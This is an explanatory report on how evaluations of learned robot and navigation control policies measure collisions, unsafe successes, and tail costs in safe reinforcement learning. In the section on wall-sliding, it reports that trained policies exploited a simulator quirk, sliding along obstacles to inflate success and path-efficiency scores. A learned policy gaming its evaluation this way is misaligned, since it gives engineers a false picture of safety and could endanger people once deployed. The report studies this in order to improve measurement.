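# Reporting collisions and other rare, severe failures in evaluations of learned control policies

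## What do evaluations of learned control policies usually report?

A learned control policy is a trained function that turns observations into the actions of a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body. The observations might be camera images, laser range readings or joint angles, and the actions might be wheel speeds or motor commands. Engineers train these policies mainly by reinforcement learning, where the policy improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, or by imitation, where it learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. Engineers can learn little from inspecting the trained network about whether the robot will ever drive into someone, so most evidence about safety comes from running the policy many times and counting what happens. Papers usually lead with the share of runs that reached the goal, which can be very high even if the robot knocked someone down in a few of the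 remaining runs.

### One robot, one room

In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot crossing a 12 by 12 metre room with 20 people walking in it. The robot has a radius of 0.2 metres and a top speed of one metre per second. At each time step, the policy takes in the people's positions and a forecast of where they will walk next, and it outputs a velocity. One attempt to cross the room is an *episode*, which ends when the robot reaches its goal, hits someone or reaches the 50-second time limit.

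The results depend on two kinds of random seed. A *training seed* fixes one training run, so the same method with three training seeds yields three different policies. An *evaluation seed* fixes where the people in the test start and where they head. Yao and colleagues trained with three training seeds and ran each policy through 1,250 crossings drawn with five evaluation seeds. Readers would learn more about those three policies from additional crossings, but very little about what a fourth training run would have produced.

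All of those crossings took place in a *simulator*, a program that computes how the robot and the people move. Yao and colleagues also tested their policy outdoors in *hardware trials* (runs on a physical robot), using a wheeled robot. They describe safe behaviour in sparse and dense crowds, but their main text doesn't give the number of trials, so there is no hardware collision rate to compare with the simulated one. The missing rate matters because simulated collision rates depend heavily on how the simulated people behave. Policies that Yao and colleagues trained among simulated people who step around the robot collided in 0.93% of test crossings among such people, but in 49.52% of crossings among people who ignored the robot.

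### The measures and their denominators

Most of the numbers in a results table are averages over episodes, but not always over the same episodes.

| Measure | What it adds up | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | episodes that reach the goal | all episodes |
| Collision rate | episodes with at least one collision | all episodes |
| Timeout rate | episodes still short of the goal at the time limit | all episodes |
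| Average return | each episode's total reward | all episodes |
| Average episodic cost | each episode's total safety penalty | all episodes |
| Path efficiency | shortest route over distance travelled, zero for a failure | all episodes |
| Navigation time | seconds taken to reach the goal | successful episodes only |

The best version of the policy from Yao and colleagues has a success rate of 96.93%, a collision rate of 2.93% and a timeout rate of 0.13%. These add up to 100%, apart from rounding, because every crossing ends in exactly one of the three ways. Over three policies and 3,750 crossings, the rates correspond to 3,635 arrivals, 110 collisions and 5 timeouts.

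Reinforcement learning trains a policy to increase its return. In this case the robot receives a reward of 10 for arriving, −20 for a collision and 2 for each metre of progress towards the goal. If the goal is 10 metres away, arriving without a collision gives a return of 30, and colliding at the halfway point gives a return of −10.

Episodic cost is a separate total that includes only penalties. Yao and colleagues draw zones around each person's current and predicted positions. The robot incurs a penalty proportional to how deep it goes into a zone, and these penalties add up over the crossing, so a robot can have a high episodic cost without touching anyone.

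Path efficiency usually appears as SPL, "success weighted by path length". Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-SAFE*, a simulated test of navigation through city streets, give the standard formula:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{L_i^{*}}{\max(L_i^{*}, L_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ reached the goal and 0 otherwise, $L_i^{*}$ is the length of the reference route, and $L_i$ is the distance the robot covered. A robot that reaches the goal in 12.5 metres when the reference route is 10 metres scores 0.8. The formula does not account for collisions unless the definition of success excludes them.

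Navigation time differs from the other measures because its average includes only the crossings the policy completes. A policy that hits people in crowded crossings and arrives only in easy ones will therefore have a good average time.

Evaluations also define "success" differently. *VLAN* (2026), a navigation benchmark, counts a run as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without touching anything on the way. This is a *safe success rate*. The benchmark also reports separately how often the robot reached the goal and how often it avoided contact. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, defines task success "independent of safety". A 95% success rate is therefore a much stronger result under *VLAN*'s definition than under *MANIGUARD*'s.

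Papers define "collision rate" in at least three ways. *TANGO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a humanoid robot to follow written instructions through cluttered rooms, defines it as the share of episodes with at least one collision. It cites *VLNVerse* (2025) for the measure, but that benchmark describes it as the frequency of collision events during an episode. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), divides the number of collisions in each episode by the number of time steps and then averages the results. If a test consisted of a single 400-step episode with four collisions, the collision rate would be 100%, 4 or 1%, depending on the definition.

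### Percentiles and confidence intervals

If the 95th percentile of some quantity is 3, then 95% of episodes had a value of 3 or less, but the percentile doesn't show how high the rest went. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) describes a guard that overrides a navigation policy when depth readings suggest that the next step would hit something. In one test run, the 95th percentile was 3 overrides per episode, while the worst episode had 9. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a stated fraction of the worst outcomes, so it reflects extreme values that a percentile leaves out.

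A confidence interval addresses a different problem, the limited number of episodes in a test. It gives a range of underlying rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. If the whole test were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true rate. Suppose one robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and another in 14 of 20. The Wilson formula, a common choice for success rates, gives roughly 70% to 97% for the first and 48% to 85% for the second. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, Abuelsamen (2026) points out that with twenty trials each, a gap of twenty percentage points between two methods is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

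The "±" in a results table may or may not be such an interval, and readers have to check the caption to find out. In the crowd-navigation paper it is the standard deviation across three training seeds, so it measures how much the three policies differed. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025), a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, uses the same sign for a 95% confidence interval. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) plots means over three seeds with 95% intervals around them.

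### The usual results table, and what it leaves out

Evaluations of robot arms usually report success rates and little else. In *NF-VLA*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It completed 1,967 of 2,000 episodes (98.35%) on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. If the episodes are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 97.7% to 98.8%. Giving both the count and the denominator is good reporting by the field's standards. But the success rate treats all 33 failures alike, so a gripper that closes on air counts the same as an arm that sweeps a glass off the table. It also doesn't show whether the arm hit anything during the 1,967 successes.

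Deng and colleagues followed the benchmark's convention here. Wang and colleagues write that manipulation is "most often evaluated by binary success", and their comparison of six earlier benchmarks lists a success measure for all six and measures of how the robot behaved along the way for none. Their own results suggest that success rates can miss large differences in behavior. On a block-stacking task, two policies had similar success rates, 4% and 6%, but one averaged 23.6 self-collisions (contacts between parts of the robot's own body) per episode and the other averaged 2.0.

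Navigation papers report collisions more often, though not consistently, even within one paper. The first results table in *TANGO* covers ordinary simulated rooms and gives success, path efficiency and two measures of how close the robot came to its goal, but not collisions. A second table covers rooms with added obstacles, where the policy reached the goal in 43.75% of episodes and collided in 9.90%, compared with 15.81% for the strongest competing system. The hardware table instead gives the average number of collisions per trial. Over 15 trials in each of three settings, the real robot succeeded 12, 8 and 10 times and averaged 0.40, 1.07 and 0.73 collisions. Li and colleagues state that this count differs from the simulated rate. An average of 0.40 over 15 trials means six collisions, which could have occurred in six separate trials or all in one.

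Papers often report hardware results in even less detail. Of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey, 89 report tests on a real robot, and 19 of those omit the number of runs. Among papers that give a count per task or condition, the most common is 10. One good exception is *Dear LLaVA, Please Drive* (2026), which scores each hardware run on three yes-or-no questions, including whether the robot touched anything. It also reports raw counts to avoid overstating a small sample, in line with the best-practice paper by Kress-Gazit and colleagues.

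Even a relatively full table omits most of what a safety engineer would ask first. The crowd-navigation table has seven columns: the three outcome rates, navigation time, path length, the share of time the robot spent intruding on people's paths, and the average distance to people during those intrusions. No column records the robot's speed at impact, or whether the robot drove into a standing person or a walking person brushed against the robot. The distance column is an average, so it omits the minimum clearance, which is the smallest gap reached in each episode. The table combines the three policies into one mean and one spread, so a reader cannot recover the worst policy's results.

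### What "rare but severe" means

A failure is rare but severe if it has a low probability in any one episode and causes a harm that ordinary successes do not offset. If the robot badly injures someone once in 10,000 crossings and makes 200 crossings a day, it will injure someone about once every fifty days on average. Such an injury is rare per crossing but not over the robot's working life. Nine prompt deliveries plausibly make up for a late one, but they do not make up for a broken hip. Whether successes can offset a harm is a moral question, and calculating an average does not settle it.

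By this standard, the 2.93% collision rate above does not measure rare, severe failures. One crossing in 34 ended in a collision, which is not rare, and the simulation does not establish that any of those collisions would have hurt anyone. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* likewise criticizes collision rates in general because the measure "treats all collisions equally regardless of severity".

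Frequent light contact is a separate phenomenon from severe harm, though its high rates are easy to mistake for evidence about such harm. Pham and colleagues ran six published navigation agents in simulated homes and found contact in 38.5% to 56.8% of the successful episodes. The simulator flags a contact when it has to shorten a forward step to keep the agent on the walkable floor. It does not compute impact forces or rigid-body collisions. The finding is therefore good evidence that these agents often scrape along walls and furniture, but it provides almost none about how often one of them would injure somebody.

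*RT-SAFE* counts both recoverable and severe collisions. In its most crowded setting, the eight AI models tested averaged 40.7 collisions per episode. Most of these are recoverable and delay the agent by seconds at most, but a collision with a vehicle ends the episode immediately. Since agents still reached the destination in 94.1% of these episodes, at most about 6% can have ended in a vehicle collision. Almost all of the collisions were therefore recoverable, and a method could halve the average without making vehicle collisions any less likely. Few benchmarks measure severe failures separately. *MANIGUARD* allows for a rate of irreversible violations, but its first release designates no violation as irreversible, so it reports no such rate.

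Other failures, such as timeouts, usually harm nobody. In a timeout, the robot waits for a gap in the crowd until its time runs out. Timeouts and collisions lower a success rate equally, so the rate can be a misleading way to compare methods. Two older methods in the crowd-navigation comparison are an example. Model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short path by optimisation, succeeded in 73.76% of crossings, while the social-force method, which steers as if people exerted a repelling force, succeeded in 15.60%. Yet the social-force robot collided less often, in 21.44% of crossings against 25.52%, because most of its failures were timeouts. Someone choosing between the two by success rate would therefore have picked the one that collides more often. Neither is safe enough to use in a crowd, and even a timeout can be dangerous, since a robot stalled in front of a fire exit is a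 hazard.

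## How can a policy succeed and still be unsafe?

Many tests let an episode continue after a collision. A robot can then run into a table, carry on to its goal and score a success, and the success rate doesn't show the collision. In the crowd-crossing test by Yao and colleagues, a collision ended the episode, so a robot that reached its goal could not have hit anyone on the way.

### Four outcomes, two published rates

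Two yes-or-no questions sort every episode into one of four outcomes: did the robot reach the goal, and did it collide with anything?

| | No collision | At least one collision |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | safe success | unsafe success |
| Goal not reached | failure without a collision, such as a timeout | failure with a collision |

The success rate is the total of the top row, and the collision rate is the total of the right-hand column. Papers that print both still leave the four cells open. Suppose two policies each attempt 1,000 trips and succeed in 900. Policy A fails only by timeout, and policy B fails only by collision. If their successful trips are all free of contact, their collision rates are 0% and 10%, which tells them apart even though their success rates don't. But suppose policy A also hits something on 100 of its successful trips:

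| Outcome of 1,000 episodes | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 800 | 900 |
| Unsafe success | 100 | 0 |
| Failure without a collision | 100 | 0 |
| Failure with a collision | 0 | 100 |
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Collision rate | 10% | 10% |
| Safe success rate | 80% | 90% |

The two policies now have the same two published rates, but B completes 100 more trips without a collision. B isn't necessarily safer, because A's collisions might be light brushes that it could drive away from, while B's might be crashes. Alternatively, A's collisions might be just as violent as B's, but the simulator lets the robot continue after them.

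The two rates do put limits on the missing number. If $s$ is the success rate, $c$ the collision rate and $u$ the share of all episodes that are unsafe successes, then

$$\max(0,\; s + c - 1) \;\le\; u \;\le\; \min(s, c)$$

The share of episodes that are unsafe successes, $u$, can't exceed the success rate or the collision rate. If more episodes have collisions than fail, at least the excess must be unsafe successes. For a policy with a 95% success rate and a 40% collision rate, $u$ therefore lies between 35% and 40%. If both rates are 50%, $u$ could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

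One more number completes the table, and the most useful choice is the safe success rate. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, define it as

$$\text{safe success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,(1 - V_i)$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ reached the goal and $V_i$ is 1 if the robot broke the task's safety condition. They count violations instead of collisions because a gripper has to touch things to do its job. Across four policies, the success rate was 33.74%, the violation rate 69.66% and the safe success rate 9.84%. Subtraction gives the rest: 23.90% of episodes were unsafe successes, 45.76% were failures with a violation, and 20.50% were failures without one. About 71% of the successes were therefore unsafe. From the success and violation rates alone, a reader could have put unsafe successes anywhere between 3.4% and 33.7% of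 episodes. The 71% doesn't carry over to ordinary tasks, since Luo and colleagues built each of their 97 tasks so that an obvious way of doing it would be unsafe.

No single cell is enough to judge a policy's safety. When Luo and colleagues added a description of the specific hazard to the robot's instructions, unsafe successes fell from 23.90% to 16.11% of episodes. Safe successes also fell, from 9.84% to 5.91%, so the policies were completing fewer tasks rather than completing them more safely. A policy called GR00T had the lowest violation rate on tasks that test whether the robot leaves objects in a stable position, but it also had the lowest overall success rate, 10.62%, so it may rarely have got far enough to leave anything unstable.

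The safe success rate also has a limitation, because it groups together all outcomes other than a clean success. *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used it for hardware trials on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. On walks from one room to another, the paper's method raised safe successes from 6 in 20 to 9 in 20. The other 11 walks might have ended in the wrong place or against a door frame, and the rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

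### How a collision ends up inside a success

The simplest way for a policy to succeed and still be unsafe is for the evaluation to let episodes continue after a collision. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated reaching study, the tip of the arm can pass through a pillar, so success stays near 100% even for a policy that collides in 80% of episodes. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) likewise records a robot's contact with a panel but lets the episode continue. *ESCAPE* (2026), a paper on collision avoidance for robot arms, instead counts a trial as a failure if the arm touches its surroundings or itself. Letting an episode continue is reasonable, since real robots often carry on after a bump, as long as researchers record and report the collision.

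Many success tests also check only where things end up. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) gives a working group's recommendations for testing robots that search for objects. A robot succeeds if it chooses to stop at a reachable spot that is close to the object and from which it can see the object. These conditions don't cover what the robot hit on the way. Tests for robot arms have the same gap. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the robot has to put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle is standing on the can. The bottle falls when the robot moves the can, but the standard test records a success because the can is on the plate.

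An evaluation may record a success even if the object's final position is wrong. *OpenRUA* (2026) checks the goal condition at every time step and, once it has recorded a success, keeps it whatever happens afterwards. An object that landed on a shelf and then rolled off could therefore count as correctly placed. Luo and colleagues instead keep the simulation running for five seconds after the robot reaches the goal, to detect any object that slides or falls.

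*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often policies succeed unsafely on ordinary benchmark tasks. It kept the tasks and success tests of two simulated benchmarks and added safety rules, such as a 200-newton limit on contact force and a 5-millimetre limit on moving objects that aren't part of the task. On LIBERO's tabletop tasks, fifteen policies had success rates above 90%, but each broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of episodes. On RoboCasa-365's kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes broke a rule. The policy with the highest success rate there, 81.9%, ranked sixth of nine by share of episodes without a violation.

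Some of these violations may reflect the rules more than the policies. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule. The task as designed may be impossible without some contact that the rules forbid, but Fan and colleagues leave that question open. They also ran a small hardware pilot with a low-cost arm, checking two of their eight kinds of rule, and found 4 unsafe runs among 26 successes. The 95% Wilson interval is about 6% to 34%, so the pilot confirms that unsafe successes happen on real robots but gives only a rough idea of how often.

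In the simulated tests, policies broke a rule less often when they succeeded (22% of episodes) than when they failed (58%). But successes were so much more common that they made up roughly two thirds of all episodes with a violation. Someone who reviewed only the failures would have missed these.

### Sliding along walls

In some navigation simulators, a robot can make progress while colliding with a wall. When it drives into the wall at an angle, many simulators cancel the part of the movement that points into the wall and keep the part that runs along it. A robot that is touching a wall and tries to move 25 centimetres at 30 degrees to it still slides about 22 centimetres along it. Many real robots, by contrast, have bump sensors that stop them on contact.

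Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that policies exploit sliding. They tested nine navigation policies on a small wheeled robot in a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles, and then in a 3D scan of the same room in Habitat, a widely used simulator for indoor navigation, with 405 runs in each setting. With sliding on, all but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Some policies had learned to cut corners in simulation by sliding around obstacles. This also raised their path-efficiency scores, because Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even when that line passed through a wall.

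Kadian and colleagues then searched over two settings, sliding and the amount of random error in the robot's movements. The best match, with sliding off and no added error, raised the correlation to 0.844. They chose those settings using the same nine policies, so 0.844 is probably optimistic. The case against sliding is still strong because the change was large and the mechanism is clear. The organisers of the 2020 Habitat Challenge turned sliding off, and Batra and colleagues listed four other simulators that had it on by default.

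### Six agents, with and without sliding

Sliding nevertheless remained the usual setting for robots that follow written directions. In October 2026, Pham and colleagues measured its effect with a benchmark called VLN-SAFE. An agent gets an instruction such as "go downstairs, turn left and stop by the kitchen table" and must follow it through a 3D scan of a real building. An episode succeeds if the agent chooses to stop within 3 metres of the goal, measured along the walkable route, before using 500 actions.

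The test used six published agents without retraining them: Seq2Seq and CMA, which are small neural networks from 2020; StreamVLN and OmniNav, which are large models that turn images and text into movements; and ETPNav and ETP-R1, which plan over a map of waypoints. Each agent ran the same 1,839 episodes under two settings, in buildings it was not trained in. Under *sliding*, a forward step that would leave the walkable floor moves the agent along the edge instead. Under *blocking*, the simulator rejects the step and the agent stays roughly where it was. Everything else was the same, including the order of the episodes and the random seed.

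| Agent | Success rate, sliding | Success rate, blocking | Successes with contact, sliding | Safe success rate, sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% | 29.2% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% | 37.7% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 34.0% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% | 34.4% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% | 17.8% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% | 12.9% |

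The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes without contact. OmniNav had the highest success rate but also the highest share of successes with contact, so it drops from first place to fourth on safe success. For each of the other five agents, close to 40% of successes involved contact, even though their success rates ranged from 22% to 65%.

In a typical success with contact, the first contact came 32% to 46% of the way through the episode, well before arrival. Pham and colleagues also ran the two waypoint planners on a second set of instructions, with longer routes and a different simulated body. On that set, 79.1% of ETP-R1's successes and 78.3% of ETPNav's involved contact.

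Switching to blocking cut success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav lost more than half of its successes and fell to third place. Depending on the agent, 44% to 91% of successes with contact became failures, compared with 11% to 42% of clean successes. The failures among clean successes are unexpected, because an agent that touches nothing should move identically under both settings. Randomness in the agents, or contact too slight for the simulator to flag, may explain them. Blocked contact probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

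He and colleagues separately found a similar effect when they changed only the simulator's response to contact, from sliding to blocking. StreamVLN's success rate fell from 57.1% to 30.3%, close to the fall from 56.0% to 27.7% in VLN-SAFE. Two other agents, JanusVLN and DualVLN, fell from 58.0% to 24.8% and from 65.3% to 51.5%. He and colleagues warn that these drops don't measure how many of the original successes depended on sliding. Once a step is blocked, the agent sees different images and makes different choices for the rest of the episode. Developers also built many of these agents with sliding enabled, so the agents may never have learned to handle being blocked.

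Under blocking, the share of successes with contact fell for five of the six agents, to between 17.6% and 48.4%. However, the average share of actions that led to contact rose, from 4.0–8.0% under sliding to 13.9–62.4% under blocking. The share of successes with contact fell because many of the episodes with contact had become failures, not because the agents had become more careful.

The success rate can also fail to show improvements in safety. When Pham and colleagues added their collision guard to ETP-R1 with sliding on, the safe success rate rose from 37.7% to 50.1%, while the success rate went from 64.6% to 63.8%, a difference well within chance.

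The measured collision rate also depends on how researchers detect contact. Some navigation software doesn't expose the simulator's contact signal, so researchers infer a collision when the agent is told to move forward and stays put. VLN-SAFE includes a version of this test, which registers a collision only if the agent moves less than 0.1 millimetres. A sliding agent usually moves much further, so the test missed 77.7% to 87.6% of the episodes in which the simulator had flagged contact. The test found contact in 6.4% of ETP-R1's successes, while the simulator flagged it in 41.7%. The test is good at finding stuck agents, but it greatly undercounts collisions when sliding is on.

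VLN-SAFE is strong evidence that success rates depend on how a simulator handles contact. But its contact flag records only that a movement was shortened, without the force or speed of the contact, so the frequent contact it reports doesn't show how often a robot would seriously hurt someone. The simulation also has no moving people, and Pham and colleagues have not tested their guard on a physical robot.

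Blocking doesn't make a simulation realistic, either. The simulated body in VLN-SAFE, for example, can't fall over. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, ran one navigation policy on a simulated humanoid, first with idealised movement and then with a controller that had to make the robot walk. The robot never fell with idealised movement but fell in 25.69% of episodes with the controller, and the success rate dropped from 21.31% to 13.51%. Fall rates also vary between robots, ranging from 2.7% to 71.0% in *HumanoidVLN* (2026), a simulated comparison of four navigation models on four humanoids.

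### Why a pooled collision count also misleads

The total number of collisions in a test, or the average per episode, doesn't show how much contact occurred in successful episodes, because failed episodes can account for most of the count. In VLN-SAFE, successful episodes contained only 1.2% to 42.1% of each agent's *collision steps* (actions that led to contact) under sliding. An agent that gets stuck can push against the same wall hundreds of times before the episode ends, so a few such episodes can add more collision steps than all the brief contacts in the rest of the test.

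With sliding on, StreamVLN averaged 26.0 collision steps per episode, almost seven times ETP-R1's 3.9. Yet a slightly smaller share of StreamVLN's successful episodes involved contact (38.5% against 41.7%). The average over all episodes mostly reflects what happens when an agent gets stuck, so collisions in successful episodes need to be counted separately to show how cleanly a robot completes its trips. Collisions in failed episodes still matter because they can also injure people.

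The share of steps with contact also depends on how it is averaged. For DualVLN under blocking, He and colleagues got 13.22% when they calculated the share for each episode and then averaged the episodes. They got 34.00% when they pooled the steps from all episodes, which gives long episodes more weight.

A pooled count also depends on how a collision is defined. Pham and colleagues define a *collision event* as an unbroken run of collision steps, so fifty consecutive steps of pushing against a wall are one event. When they added their guard to OmniNav under blocking, collision steps fell from 18.7 to 7.1 per episode, but collision events rose from 3.36 to 6.27. The guard had broken long pushes into several short contacts. This is an improvement if the main danger is a robot pinning someone against a wall, but the guard may have made things worse if the main danger is the initial impact.

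## Why can an acceptable average cost hide dangerous episodes?

Averages cause trouble in training as well as evaluation, because many methods for training safe policies define safety as an average. In *safe reinforcement learning*, the policy usually receives two numbers at each time step: a reward for progress and a cost for doing something unsafe. The goal of training is to maximize average return while keeping average episodic cost within a set limit.

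### The expected-cost constraint

If $R$ is the total reward in an episode, $C$ the episodic cost and $d$ the budget, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the episodes it could produce. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements. The main alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward, and then someone has to choose the size of the penalty. If it is too small the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large the robot may learn nothing. A budget is easier to state in advance and to check afterwards.

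Ray and colleagues also released a set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym, which *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later extended. A robot incurs cost when it enters a hazard (a marked circle on the floor that it can drive through), touches a pillar or knocks a vase. By default, each kind of violation adds 1 to the cost for every step on which it happens, so a budget of 25 in a 1,000-step episode allows about 25 unsafe steps on average.

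The budget doesn't limit the cost of any single episode. Suppose 90 of 100 episodes cost 0 and the other 10 cost 100. The mean is 10, well inside a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. If each step costs at most 1, a policy could spend all 1,000 steps of every fortieth episode in a hazard and still average 25, as long as the other episodes cost 0. Many training methods can't correct this because they adjust the weight on cost according to the mean alone, so two policies with the same mean get the same adjustment, however differently their costs are spread.

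*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of this problem. At each step the policy goes left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. If average damage may not exceed 5, the best policy without a memory goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. About a sixth of its episodes then have no damage, a third have more than 5 units, and one in 38 has 20 or more. A policy that counts its steps could instead go left exactly five times and then stop. Both policies meet the limit and have an average reward of 5, so the expected-cost constraint does not favor the steadier one. A constraint that damage must never exceed 5 in any episode would rule out the first policy.

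A very tight average budget does limit how often episodes go wrong, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show. If every unsafe step costs 1, the share of episodes with any unsafe step can't exceed the average number of unsafe steps:

$$\Pr(C \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[C]$$

To guarantee a violation in at most 1% of episodes this way, the budget would have to be 0.01, 2,500 times tighter than 25. At a budget of 25, the inequality is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Mestres and colleagues also considered constraining the probability directly, but found that this tended to stall learning, possibly because one yes-or-no signal per episode gives the policy little to learn from.

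### Quantiles and CVaR

Measuring the worst episodes separately is a more direct way to find the problem. Let $F(c)$ be the share of episodes that cost $c$ or less. The quantile at level $u$ is the smallest cost that covers a share $u$ of episodes:

$$q_u = \min\{c : F(c) \ge u\}$$

In the 90/10 example, the quantile at 0.9 is 0, because exactly 90% of episodes cost nothing. Someone who replaced the mean with the 90th percentile would make the policy look even safer. Conditional value at risk avoids this by averaging over the whole tail:

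$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q_u \, du$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of episodes in the tail, so CVaR at 0.1 averages the worst 10%. In the example it is 100.

Papers often use a simpler formula for CVaR that can give badly wrong results here. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) also writes CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the quantile. The two formulas agree when costs vary continuously, but episodic costs often include many exact zeros. In the 90/10 example, the quantile is 0 and every episode costs at least 0, so the simpler formula averages all 100 episodes and gives 10. Notation also varies, and what this report calls CVaR at 0.05, the worst 5%, appears as "CVaR@95" in *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026).

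To estimate CVaR at 0.1 from 100 episodes, sort the costs from lowest to highest, $C_{(1)}, \dots, C_{(100)}$, and average the last ten:

$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_{0.1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)}$$

This estimate is noisy because it uses only ten of the episodes. Suppose each episode has a 10% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing, so the true CVaR is 100. About a fifth of 100-episode tests will contain seven or fewer bad episodes and give an estimate of 70 or less. Tests with more than ten bad episodes still give 100, so no high estimates offset the low ones. The average estimate is about 88, which makes the policy look a little safer than it is.

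Formal guarantees are weak at this sample size. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives an error bound that depends on the number of episodes in the tail rather than in the whole test. With ten tail episodes and 90% confidence, its margin of error is at least nine tenths of the possible range of costs. Typical errors are much smaller, because the bound has to hold for every distribution within that range. The bound also requires a known maximum cost. A time limit sets one when cost counts unsafe steps, but a cost measured in injuries or money may have no maximum.

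Smaller tests are worse still. Hou and colleagues evaluated each policy on 20 episodes, so their worst 5% is a single episode.

### Which tail?

The choice of tail fraction can decide whether a policy passes. This table compares two invented policies against a budget of 25:

| Average over | 10% of episodes cost 100 | 0.1% of episodes cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 10 | 1 |
| Worst 50% | 20 | 2 |
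| Worst 25% | 40 | 4 |
| Worst 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Worst 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Worst 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 |

The first policy passes if cost is averaged over the worst half of episodes, but fails if it is averaged over the worst quarter. The second passes even when only the worst 10% count, because its one terrible episode in 1,000 is averaged with 99 harmless ones. This worst-10% average, CVaR at 0.1, is therefore a poor measure of the rare, severe failures that matter most around people.

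A 100-episode test of the second policy has about a 90% chance of containing no bad episode, in which case the estimated CVaR is 0. If the test contains one, the estimate is at least 100. The true value is 10. A smaller fraction helps only if the test has far more episodes, since even ten episodes in the worst 0.1% require a test of 10,000. Authors should also choose the fraction before they see the results, so that they can't pick one that their policy passes.

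### How large are the tails in practice?

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, October 2026) measured the tails of the cost distributions for five standard safe-learning algorithms. Three of these, SAC-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, add an adjustable weight on cost to an existing learning algorithm. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, build the cost constraint into each policy update.

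Tetteh and Fleming tested trained policies on three simulated navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In PointGoal1, a small robot drives to successive goals while avoiding hazards. PointGoal2 has more hazards and adds vases, and in PointButton1 the robot must press the right buttons while avoiding hazards and moving objects. They ran each policy for 100 fresh episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25. They call a policy *tail-safe* if its CVaR at 0.1 is also within 25.

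| Task | Algorithm | Tail cost ÷ budget | CVaR at 0.1 | Mean cost | Return | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.4 | 110 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 4.6 | 116 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 5.4 | 134 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 5.6 | 139 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 9.2 | 229 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
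| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 9.8 | 246 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 14.0 | 350 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 14.1 | 353 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 18.2 | 455 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |

None of the nine results, which cover 25 training runs, is tail-safe. Their tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. With violations this large, the noise in a ten-episode estimate probably doesn't change that conclusion, though it could easily change how the algorithms rank.

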